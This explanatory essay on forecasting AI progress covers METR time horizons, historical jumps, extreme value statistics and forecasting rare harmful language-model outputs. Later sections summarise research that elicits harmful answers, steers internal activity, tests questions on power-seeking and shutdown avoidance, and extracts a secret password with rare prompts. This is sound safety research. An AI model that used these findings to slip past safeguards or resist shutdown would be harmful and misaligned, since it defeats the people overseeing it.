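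The tests also showed a weakness in the logistic fit. The curve approaches 100% success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the results were now strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This happened because the new curve was steeper, whereas the original had been so shallow that it crossed 50% at too long a task length.

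Task selection matters more than any of this. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the same model runs from 5 to 66 hours. Using only METR's private tasks lowers the estimate from 12 hours to about 7.

In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian question the horizontal scale. They estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than a shared-slope logistic on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the two models' curves nearly coincide. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially,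 but they warn that difficulty could level off again or rise steeply for tasks longer than those in the suite.

Errors in the human times also change the estimated time horizons much more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

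Using human performance as the baseline can produce an absurd time horizon. One proposal defines an AI's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops below that of METR's human testers. This gives about 4.5 hours for GPT-5 but 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. The result is so large because two logistic curves with slopes b and b′ cross at a length whose logarithm is proportional to 1/(b − b′). Claude's slope was 0.40 per doubling of task length and the humans' was 0.38, so the denominator was almost zero. METR has acknowledged that its testers may have lacked strong incentives. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's fitted human curve, Claude's horizon becomes 36 minutes.

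### Is growth levelling off?

The success curve describes one AI system at one time. A second curve, chosen separately, describes how the horizon grows from one system to the next. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then flattens, fits METR's data at least as plausibly as an exponential. Their sigmoid has its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025.

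A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for leading models from around that time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling would be about three to four hours.

Ge and colleagues fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determined the result. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling among early models as much influence as a doubling among recent ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that errors from the two methods are not directly comparable, and they present the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

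They also built a model in which training AI to reason step by step multiplies the ability of the underlying language model. Each component follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning sigmoid inflects on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough.

The simple sigmoid failed 11 days after the date on the paper, when METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. The corrected estimate is 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling the sigmoid implied.

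The two-part model has also done badly. METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, it would have reached only about eight hours by that date. The two-part model had flattened below that exponential trend by then, so it predicted even less. METR added much longer tasks for the update, so the old and new figures are not perfectly comparable, but the new figure would have to be about five times too high for the true horizon to be eight hours.

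These results rule out a ceiling of a few hours, but a much higher one remains possible. METR notes that the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Progress may also depend on whether a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

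## Does AI capability advance in small steps or rare large jumps?

The same average rate of progress can come from many small improvements or from a few large jumps separated by long periods of little progress. A jump is progress ahead of the existing trend, and its size is how early that progress came. If a model reaches a capability level seven months before the trend would have, that is a seven-month jump.

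Suppose a capability gains 1 unit a year on average and a dangerous threshold is 10 units away. At that pace, the capability reaches the threshold in ten years. The chance that it gets there in a single year depends on how the yearly gains are distributed.

| Yearly gains, with a mean of 1 | Chance of gaining over 10 units in a year | Share of long-run progress from such years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.005% | 0.05% |
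| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.6% | 18% |

If yearly gains in AI capability follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a mean of 1, the minimum gain is 1/3, and the chance that a year's gain exceeds 10 is (1/30)^1.5, or about 1 in 160. Most forecasters would never see such a year, but these years would account for nearly a fifth of all progress on average.

### Jumps in older technologies

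AI Impacts, the group behind the expert survey, looked for jumps in the history of other technologies to judge how likely a jump is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as ship size, bridge spans and the power of explosives. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from acquaintances, online questions, a bounty and image searches for steep graphs. They then pursued cases for which they could find data, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

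For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years early the record came. If a measure had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a 95-year jump. The researchers called a jump large if it was more than 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record was a real departure from it.

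*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. It describes all ten events that produced those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years.

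The scores depend heavily on which trend the researchers extended. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better. The Eiffel Tower was nearly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest existing freestanding structure. The first trend runs from prehistory and is almost flat, while the second starts in 1874, when builders were adding about two metres a year.

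### How selection changes the apparent tail

AI Impacts' figures for the ten large, robust events range from 132 years to about 8,500. A power law fitted to them has a tail index of about 0.5, low enough for the average jump to be infinite. (The estimate is one divided by the average of ln(size/100).)

That tail index is probably far too low, because people are more likely to remember big jumps. Suppose the density of true jump sizes is proportional to x^(−α−1), and the chance that someone suggests a jump of size x is proportional to x^γ. The density of suggested jumps is then proportional to x^(−(α−γ)−1), so the apparent tail index is α − γ. If people are ten times as likely to think of a jump that is ten times as large, γ is 1, and a true index of 1.5 appears as 0.5. If people favoured all large jumps equally, the index would stay the same, but large jumps would look too common.

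Measuring jumps in years of progress stretches the tail further. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the height of the tallest structures rose from 5 metres to 13 over about seven thousand years. The pyramid's extra 50 metres therefore counts as about 8,500 years of progress.

AI Impacts acknowledges that its cases are heavily skewed towards large jumps, and offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound. About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, so such jumps do happen, but the study cannot show how common they are in trends that were not selected for their jumps.

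The ten-year cut-off also excludes jumps that would matter a great deal in AI. A 2008 chess program was four years ahead of trend, so it did not count. With a doubling time of four months, four years of progress is a factor of about 4,000.

### Steps between recent AI models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 13 releases set a new record in Epoch AI's data. The average step was 2.7 points, and the two largest were 7.2 for GPT-4 and 5.9 for OpenAI's o1.

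Thirteen steps are too few to determine the shape of the tail. If steps of that average size followed an exponential distribution, the largest of 13 would have a median of 8.0 points. The median would be 8.4 under a heavy-tailed distribution with the same mean and survival function S(x) = (1 + x/1.36)^(−1.5). Both are close to GPT-4's 7.2 points. But the chance that the next step exceeds 27 points is 0.005% under the exponential and 1% under the heavy-tailed distribution. Even if the heavy-tailed distribution were right, an even chance of seeing one step that large would require about 19 years of records at the recent rate.

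A large step can also be on trend rather than a jump. GPT-4 came a year after GPT-3.5, and Epoch AI estimates that the index was rising by about 8 points a year until April 2024, so GPT-4 was roughly on trend. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a better candidate for a jump. They raised the record by 10 points between May and December 2024, about eight months ahead of the old trend. But they were only about one month ahead of the faster trend that Epoch AI estimates for the period after April 2024, about 15 points a year.

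With so few models, a jump is hard to distinguish from a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability by how well each curve predicts later results. On three measures, the best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, in which models get five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

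Older technologies often show the same combination. Grace found sharp changes in the growth rate of 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts' scoring contributes to this pattern, because the researchers usually recognised a faster trend only at its third point and scored the second point against the old, slower trend. Still, if the association is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than assume that the old trend will catch up.

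*TasteVal* (2026) may have found another change in the pace of progress. It compares AI systems' judgment about which experiments to run with that of human experts, and expresses the result as a multiplier on computing power. In the best fit, the multiplier's trend changes in December 2025, after which it doubles every 2.3 to 4.8 months. *TasteVal* tested a break at every model's release date and kept the one that most improved the fit. Some date will fit best even if the trend is steady, so this is weaker evidence than a break at a date chosen in advance.

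### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure whether an AI can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Seven months is a large gap for a trend that covered little more than a year, but such a short trend also makes the size of the gap uncertain.

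There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations securing their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

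Writers also disagree about what the trend should include. thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break from trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was itself a break. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single result above trend may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies cannot sustain, in which case the next models would fall back towards the earlier trend.

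### How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

Researchers disagree about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. The choice of measure can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. If its error rate halves every six months, going from 90% to 99% takes 20 months. Over that period, errors per step decline steadily, while the share of tasks completed barely moves at first and then surges.

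Solving open mathematical problems is an all-or-nothing measure, because a nearly correct proof does not solve a problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. This sudden surge in solved problems is a real change for mathematics, but it does not show that the models' underlying ability jumped by the same amount.

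Publication can bunch results together as well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on one Tuesday in October 2026. A daily chart of these results would show a large jump, but its date depends on when OpenAI chose to publish.

Some of the largest jumps AI Impacts found also occurred when a technology crossed a threshold. Aircraft became faster gradually after 1903, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace points out that someone tracking range and speed separately could have predicted such a jump. An AI forecaster could likewise track the individual skills that a dangerous task requires, if they know which skills those are.

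The opposite error occurs when a benchmark is too easy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar on several tests because both scored close to the maximum, and the gap became clear only when researchers released harder tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports "continued improvement" on self-contained hacking puzzles but "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps.

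Another measure, pretraining loss, could miss a jump entirely. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A breakthrough at that stage would leave the loss curve unchanged.

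### Does crossing a threshold produce a power law?

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a mechanism that could link sudden changes in AI systems to heavy-tailed losses. A control parameter, such as the computing power used for training, varies at random. If it exceeds a threshold, the system moves to a new state and causes a loss Y that depends on the distance d past the threshold; otherwise the loss is zero. Perrier concludes that Y has a Pareto-like tail.

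This is correct if the loss is greatest just past the threshold. Let Y = d^(−k) for some positive k. The loss exceeds y when d is less than y^(−1/k). If the parameter has a positive density f at the threshold, then for large y

Pr(Y > y) ≈ f · y^(−1/k)

This is a power law with α = 1/k, whatever the parameter's distribution looks like elsewhere. If k is 1 or more, the mean loss is infinite. But the mechanism works only if systems that barely cross the threshold do the most damage, and that assumption needs separate justification.

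Perrier's worked example, called a fold, has a positive exponent. The system settles at a minimum of V(x) = x³ − ax, where a is the control parameter and the threshold is at a = 0. The slope 3x² − a is zero at x = √(a/3), so the state moves further from zero as the parameter rises. If the loss is proportional to x^p, it grows like d^k with k = p/2. Leaving out constants,

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(d > y^(1/k))

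A large loss now requires a large d, so the tail of the loss depends on the tail of d. If d is exponentially distributed, the loss is also exponential when k = 1. When k = 3, the loss has a heavy tail, but not a power-law tail. The loss has a power-law tail only if d has one, and if the tail of d has index b, the tail of the loss has index b/k.

If d is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a loss of Y = 1/d exceeds 100 in 1% of crossings and 1,000 in 0.1%, while a loss of Y = d never exceeds 1.

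Perrier's theorem assumes that the distance needed for a loss of y shrinks to zero as y grows, but in the formula Perrier derives from the fold, that distance increases with y. The paper then adopts a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme losses, without deriving it from the fold. The fold does not produce a sudden jump either, since its stable state starts at zero and moves away from it continuously.

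With either exponent, the chance of a large loss cannot exceed the chance of crossing the threshold, because the loss is zero below it. Keeping the parameter well below the threshold therefore limits the risk, but this requires knowing what both are for a real AI system, which Perrier leaves open.

### Smooth progress or jumps?

Progress may be smooth because many separate improvements go into a model. Companies keep adding computing power, data and better training methods, and many moderate contributions rarely add up to a sudden jump. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes six years of predictable improvement with more computation and data, and calls the trend "steady rather than sudden". The history of technology offers some support. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 in measures close to a product's main purpose,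 such as the strength of chess programs. Overall AI capability is closer to the second kind, and many well-funded companies are trying to improve it. Both the reasoning models and Mythos Preview were less than a year ahead of trend.

The case for jumps is that the largest ones come from outside the process that produced the trend. Explosives became about four times as powerful per kilogram over a thousand years, and then nuclear weapons raised the figure by a factor of more than two thousand. They relied on newly discovered physics, a huge increase in spending and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, so studying chemical explosives would not have revealed that tail. For AI, Ge and colleagues reduce the forecasting problem to whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests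 that AI is already speeding up its own development, which would make one gain lead to the next, so the gains would no longer be independent.

The case for small steps is stronger for a broad capability index over the next year, because the record contains many ordinary steps and no enormous one. It is weaker for a specific dangerous ability, which may depend on several skills reaching a threshold together. Defenders who had planned to be ready for Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability six months before the date the trend implied would probably still have been too late.

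## What can extreme value statistics establish about AI?

In most of the forecasts so far, the tail came from a formula chosen for the whole distribution. Extreme value statistics, which engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record, models the tail separately. Its central theorems show that the tails of very different distributions come to resemble one of a few standard shapes, so an analyst can fit one of those shapes to the largest observations and ignore the rest. The method suits language models, because researchers can collect thousands of responses from the same model, but it is much less useful for arrival dates and catastrophes.

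### Two theorems about extremes

Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. It usually grows with n, so statisticians subtract a constant bₙ and divide by another constant aₙ to keep it in a fixed range. If some choice of constants makes the result settle into a stable distribution, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem limits what that distribution can be. Apart from shifts and changes of scale, it must have the form that *A different approach for choosing a threshold in peaks over threshold* (2020) gives with a single shape parameter, here called ξ:

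Pr((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

This holds wherever 1 + ξx is positive. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x)).

The exponential distribution with mean 1 shows where that last formula comes from. The chance that all n draws are below ln n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, the chance that all n draws are below n^(1/α) · x is (1 − x^(−α)/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)). Taking ten times as many draws therefore adds about 2.3 to the largest exponential value but multiplies the largest Pareto value by 10^(1/α), or 4.6 when α is 1.5.

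The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers all the values above a high threshold u, not just the largest. Under the same conditions, the amount by which a value exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

Pr(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale that depends on the threshold u, and ξ is the same number as in the first theorem. The approximation improves as u rises. The sign of ξ determines the type of tail.

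| Shape | Limit for the maximum | Tail above a high threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Fréchet | power law with α = 1/ξ | Pareto, log-logistic |
| ξ = 0 | Gumbel | close to exponential | exponential, gamma, Weibull, lognormal, inverse Gaussian |
| ξ < 0 | reversed Weibull | stops at a finite maximum, u + σ/\|ξ\| | uniform |

The mean is infinite if ξ is 1 or more, and the variance is infinite if ξ is 0.5 or more. A distribution with a ξ of 0 can still have a heavy tail. The lognormal, which belongs in the middle row, is an example.

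Neither theorem gives the height above which the approximation is good, and for a lognormal that height can be far beyond any data. For a lognormal with σ = 2, the generalised Pareto distribution that matches it locally near the 99th percentile has a ξ of about 0.62, which would mean infinite variance. At the level that one draw in a million exceeds, the matching ξ is still 0.36. An analyst with a few thousand observations would see a power law even though the data are lognormal.

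### Peaks over threshold

Early applications used the maximum of each block of data, such as the highest river level each year. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) dates the shift towards threshold methods to the early 1970s. The standard procedure, called peaks over threshold, keeps every observation above a chosen level.

The choice of level involves a compromise. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) describes the two dangers: a very high threshold leaves too little data, and a low one lets in observations that reflect the middle of the distribution. Analysts usually start with the mean excess, the average amount by which values above a level v exceed v. For a generalised Pareto tail above u, with ξ below 1, it is

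e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u)) / (1 − ξ)

For a generalised Pareto distribution, the mean excess over a level v is a straight line in v. The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises for a power law and falls for a tail with a maximum. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) points out that only generalised Pareto distributions have a straight mean excess line. The analyst plots the average excess at many levels and picks the lowest level above which the plot looks straight. If the shape parameter ξ is 1 or more, the true mean excess is infinite, but the plot does not show this because the average of any sample is finite.

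Real plots seldom show a clear threshold. In *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013), which applies the method to Finnish and Swedish data, the plot curves upwards until about 30 and then straightens, but a slight kink at 20 makes that value a candidate too. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) acknowledges that reading such plots takes subjective judgement. According to *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016), ordinary tests for comparing models cannot replace that judgement, because the threshold is not a parameter of the generalised Pareto distribution. One way round this is to model the data below the threshold too, so that the threshold becomes a parameter the analyst can estimate.

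Next, the analyst fits σ and ξ to the excesses and repeats the fit at higher thresholds. If the model is right, ξ stays the same and σ changes in a straight line. The last step is to extrapolate. If k of n observations exceed u, the chance of exceeding a much larger value x is approximately

S(x) ≈ (k/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recorded losses exceed $10 million, and that the fitted σ is $10 million and the fitted ξ is 0.5. The chance that the next loss exceeds $1 billion is then about 1 in 51,000. But with 50 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.21, so a 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.92. With σ held fixed, the chance is below one in a trillion at the low end of that interval and about 1 in 2,700 at the high end. The chance of a loss above $20 million varies only from 1.9% to 2.5% over the same interval. The theorem removes the choice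 of family, but uncertainty about ξ affects a distant extrapolation almost as much as that choice would.

### How many extreme events are enough?

When the tail is a power law, the usual estimate of its index is the Hill estimator. If X follows a Pareto distribution with minimum u, then ln(X/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimator ranks the data from largest to smallest, takes the k largest values and uses the next one, X₍ₖ₊₁₎, as the threshold:

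1/α̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1 to k

The standard error of α̂ estimated from k extreme events is about α̂/√k. With 20 events and an estimate of 1.0, it is 0.22, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. The average extreme event is 3.3 times the threshold if α is 1.44 but infinite if α is 1 or below, so 20 events are not enough to determine whether the mean is finite.

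| Estimated α | Extreme events needed before the 95% interval excludes 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 465 |
| 1.2 | 139 |
| 1.5 | 35 |
| 2.0 | 16 |

These counts include only events in the tail. If the top 5% of records count as extreme, 139 extreme events require nearly 2,800 records.

This formula also covers only sampling error. For example, the tail index of about 0.5 for historical jumps in technology has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, but that interval does not account for how people selected the jumps.

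The Hill estimator also gives a power-law exponent α even when the data don't follow a power law. For the lognormal with σ = 2, it gives an α of about 1.5 from the top 1% of a large sample and about 2.1 from the top 0.01%, although every moment of that distribution is finite. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a flat stretch, and statisticians call a plot that never flattens a "Hill horror plot".

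Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, proposed a stricter procedure. They fit a power law above every possible threshold and keep the threshold at which the fitted curve stays closest to the data. They then simulate many data sets from the fitted curve. If the real data lie further from the curve than nearly all the simulated sets do, they reject the power law. A power law that survives must still compete with alternatives such as the lognormal. For each observation above the threshold, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the two fitted densities and add these up:

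R = Σ ln(f_power(xᵢ) / f_lognormal(xᵢ))

A positive R favours the power law and a negative R the lognormal, but only if R is large compared with its random variation. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. They rejected the power law for some, and for others they could not tell it from a lognormal. With 20 events, R will rarely be large enough to distinguish the two.

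### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

These methods are better suited to language models. A company might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast failures at the larger scale from tests at the smaller one.

Each query has some probability p of producing a particular unwanted response, even if no response in the test is actually bad. Jones and colleagues turn this probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail (ξ = 0), so that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line:

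ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. This means that −ln p, where p is a query's chance of producing a bad response, shrinks by a constant factor for the riskiest queries each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad response, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. Two more drops of a quarter give a chance of about 1 in 49 for the riskiest query in 100,000.

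They justify the straight line by pointing to a similar pattern in training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation grows. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its predictions are.

In the main test, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for up to 500,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in the test. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were as follows.

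| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The normal distribution also has ξ = 0, so the theorems give no reason to prefer either method. The baseline does worse because ordinary queries, which make up most of the sample, determine its tail. It also underestimated the highest probability in 72% of its forecasts, compared with 34% for the straight line, and underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

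The choice did not always matter. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 sets of instructions. The straight line had less than half the baseline's error for single questions, but the two methods were about equally accurate for scores that combined ten questions.

The errors also varied widely around their average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The straight line was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three on average. Even when the tail is perfectly exponential, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 40% of its value. In the example above, the central forecast for the riskiest query in a billion is a 29% chance of a bad response, and moving the slope by one standard error in either direction changes that to about 9%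 or 54%. Jones and colleagues did not give uncertainty estimates for their forecasts or test an extrapolation of more than three orders of magnitude.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The method needs p for each query, and measuring p takes a lot of compute when p is small. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the probability of one specific response, which leaves out responses that give the same information in different words.

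In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models to measure the probability of any harmful response. With one response per request, 0.3% to 16.6% of the requests drew a harmful response, depending on the model. With 10,000 responses per request, 18% to 99.5% drew at least one.

Their method, importance sampling, avoids most of that effort. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful response 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a hundredth. The estimate of p from k responses is

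p̂ = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities of the response under the original and altered models. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 ordinary responses would contain no harmful one 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, and a second AI model decides what counts as harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

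They also estimated the worst case on unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but this was an easier problem than the one Jones and colleagues faced. F is the observed distribution, with no fitted tail, so the formula gives a zero chance of exceeding any τ above the highest p in the test. There were only 2.3 times as many "unseen" queries as test queries, and both sets were rewordings of the same 309 requests.

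A more worrying result was that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change p by several orders of magnitude. A test with one phrasing per request therefore provides little information about the riskiest phrasing that users will send.

### Why the forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts for each of eleven language models. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

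They divide the forecast error, meaning the forecast score minus the actual one, into three parts:

error ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

The noise comes from having only a few top scores, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from scale. With ten scores, it tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The curvature part appears when the tail of the scores is not exponential. A heavier tail makes the forecast too low, and a lighter one makes it too high. Some scores have a ceiling, and for these the line keeps rising after the real scores have stopped. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect this happened with three of four other scores they examined, including response length, though their checks could not confirm it.

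The last part is the most serious for safety. Suppose a fraction ε of inputs belongs to an unusual and much riskier kind. The chance that a test of M inputs contains none of them while a deployment of N inputs contains at least one is

(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If risky inputs occur at a rate ε of one in a hundred million, a test with a million inputs has a 99% chance of including none of them, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. When the test includes none, its scores describe only ordinary inputs. Switching to a generalised Pareto fit does not help, because it uses the same scores.

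Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast failures in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a rare kind of prompt was especially good at extracting it. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the secret, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps. Training for predictable failures cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training the agent only to perform well.

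A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In an early version without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks direct adjustments that would raise a risk score. The first attempts on real toxic prompts also failed, because the forecasts improved but the models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept replies normal for 79 of 80 ordinary prompts and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

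These experiments show that developers can partly control tail shape. But the methods need a large sample of the rare inputs during training, so they cannot protect against a kind of failure that nobody has thought to include.

### Arrival dates and catastrophes

Extreme value theorems describe many draws from one distribution, but an AI milestone arrives only once, so there is no set of extreme observations from which to estimate a tail.

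Extreme value theory does offer one argument for a Weibull distribution of arrival dates. Suppose n independent teams are pursuing a milestone, and each team's chance of reaching it by time t is about ct^p when t is small. The chance that none has succeeded is (1 − ct^p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−nct^p). This is a Weibull curve, so the time of the first success among many teams could follow a Weibull distribution even if no single team's wait does. But c and p depend on the early tail of each team's own wait, which is just as unknown as the early tail of the original forecast. If each team's wait is lognormal, the time of the first success doesn't approach a Weibull distribution as n grows. There are also only a few leading AI companies, and they are far from independent, since they use similar methods and buy the same chips.

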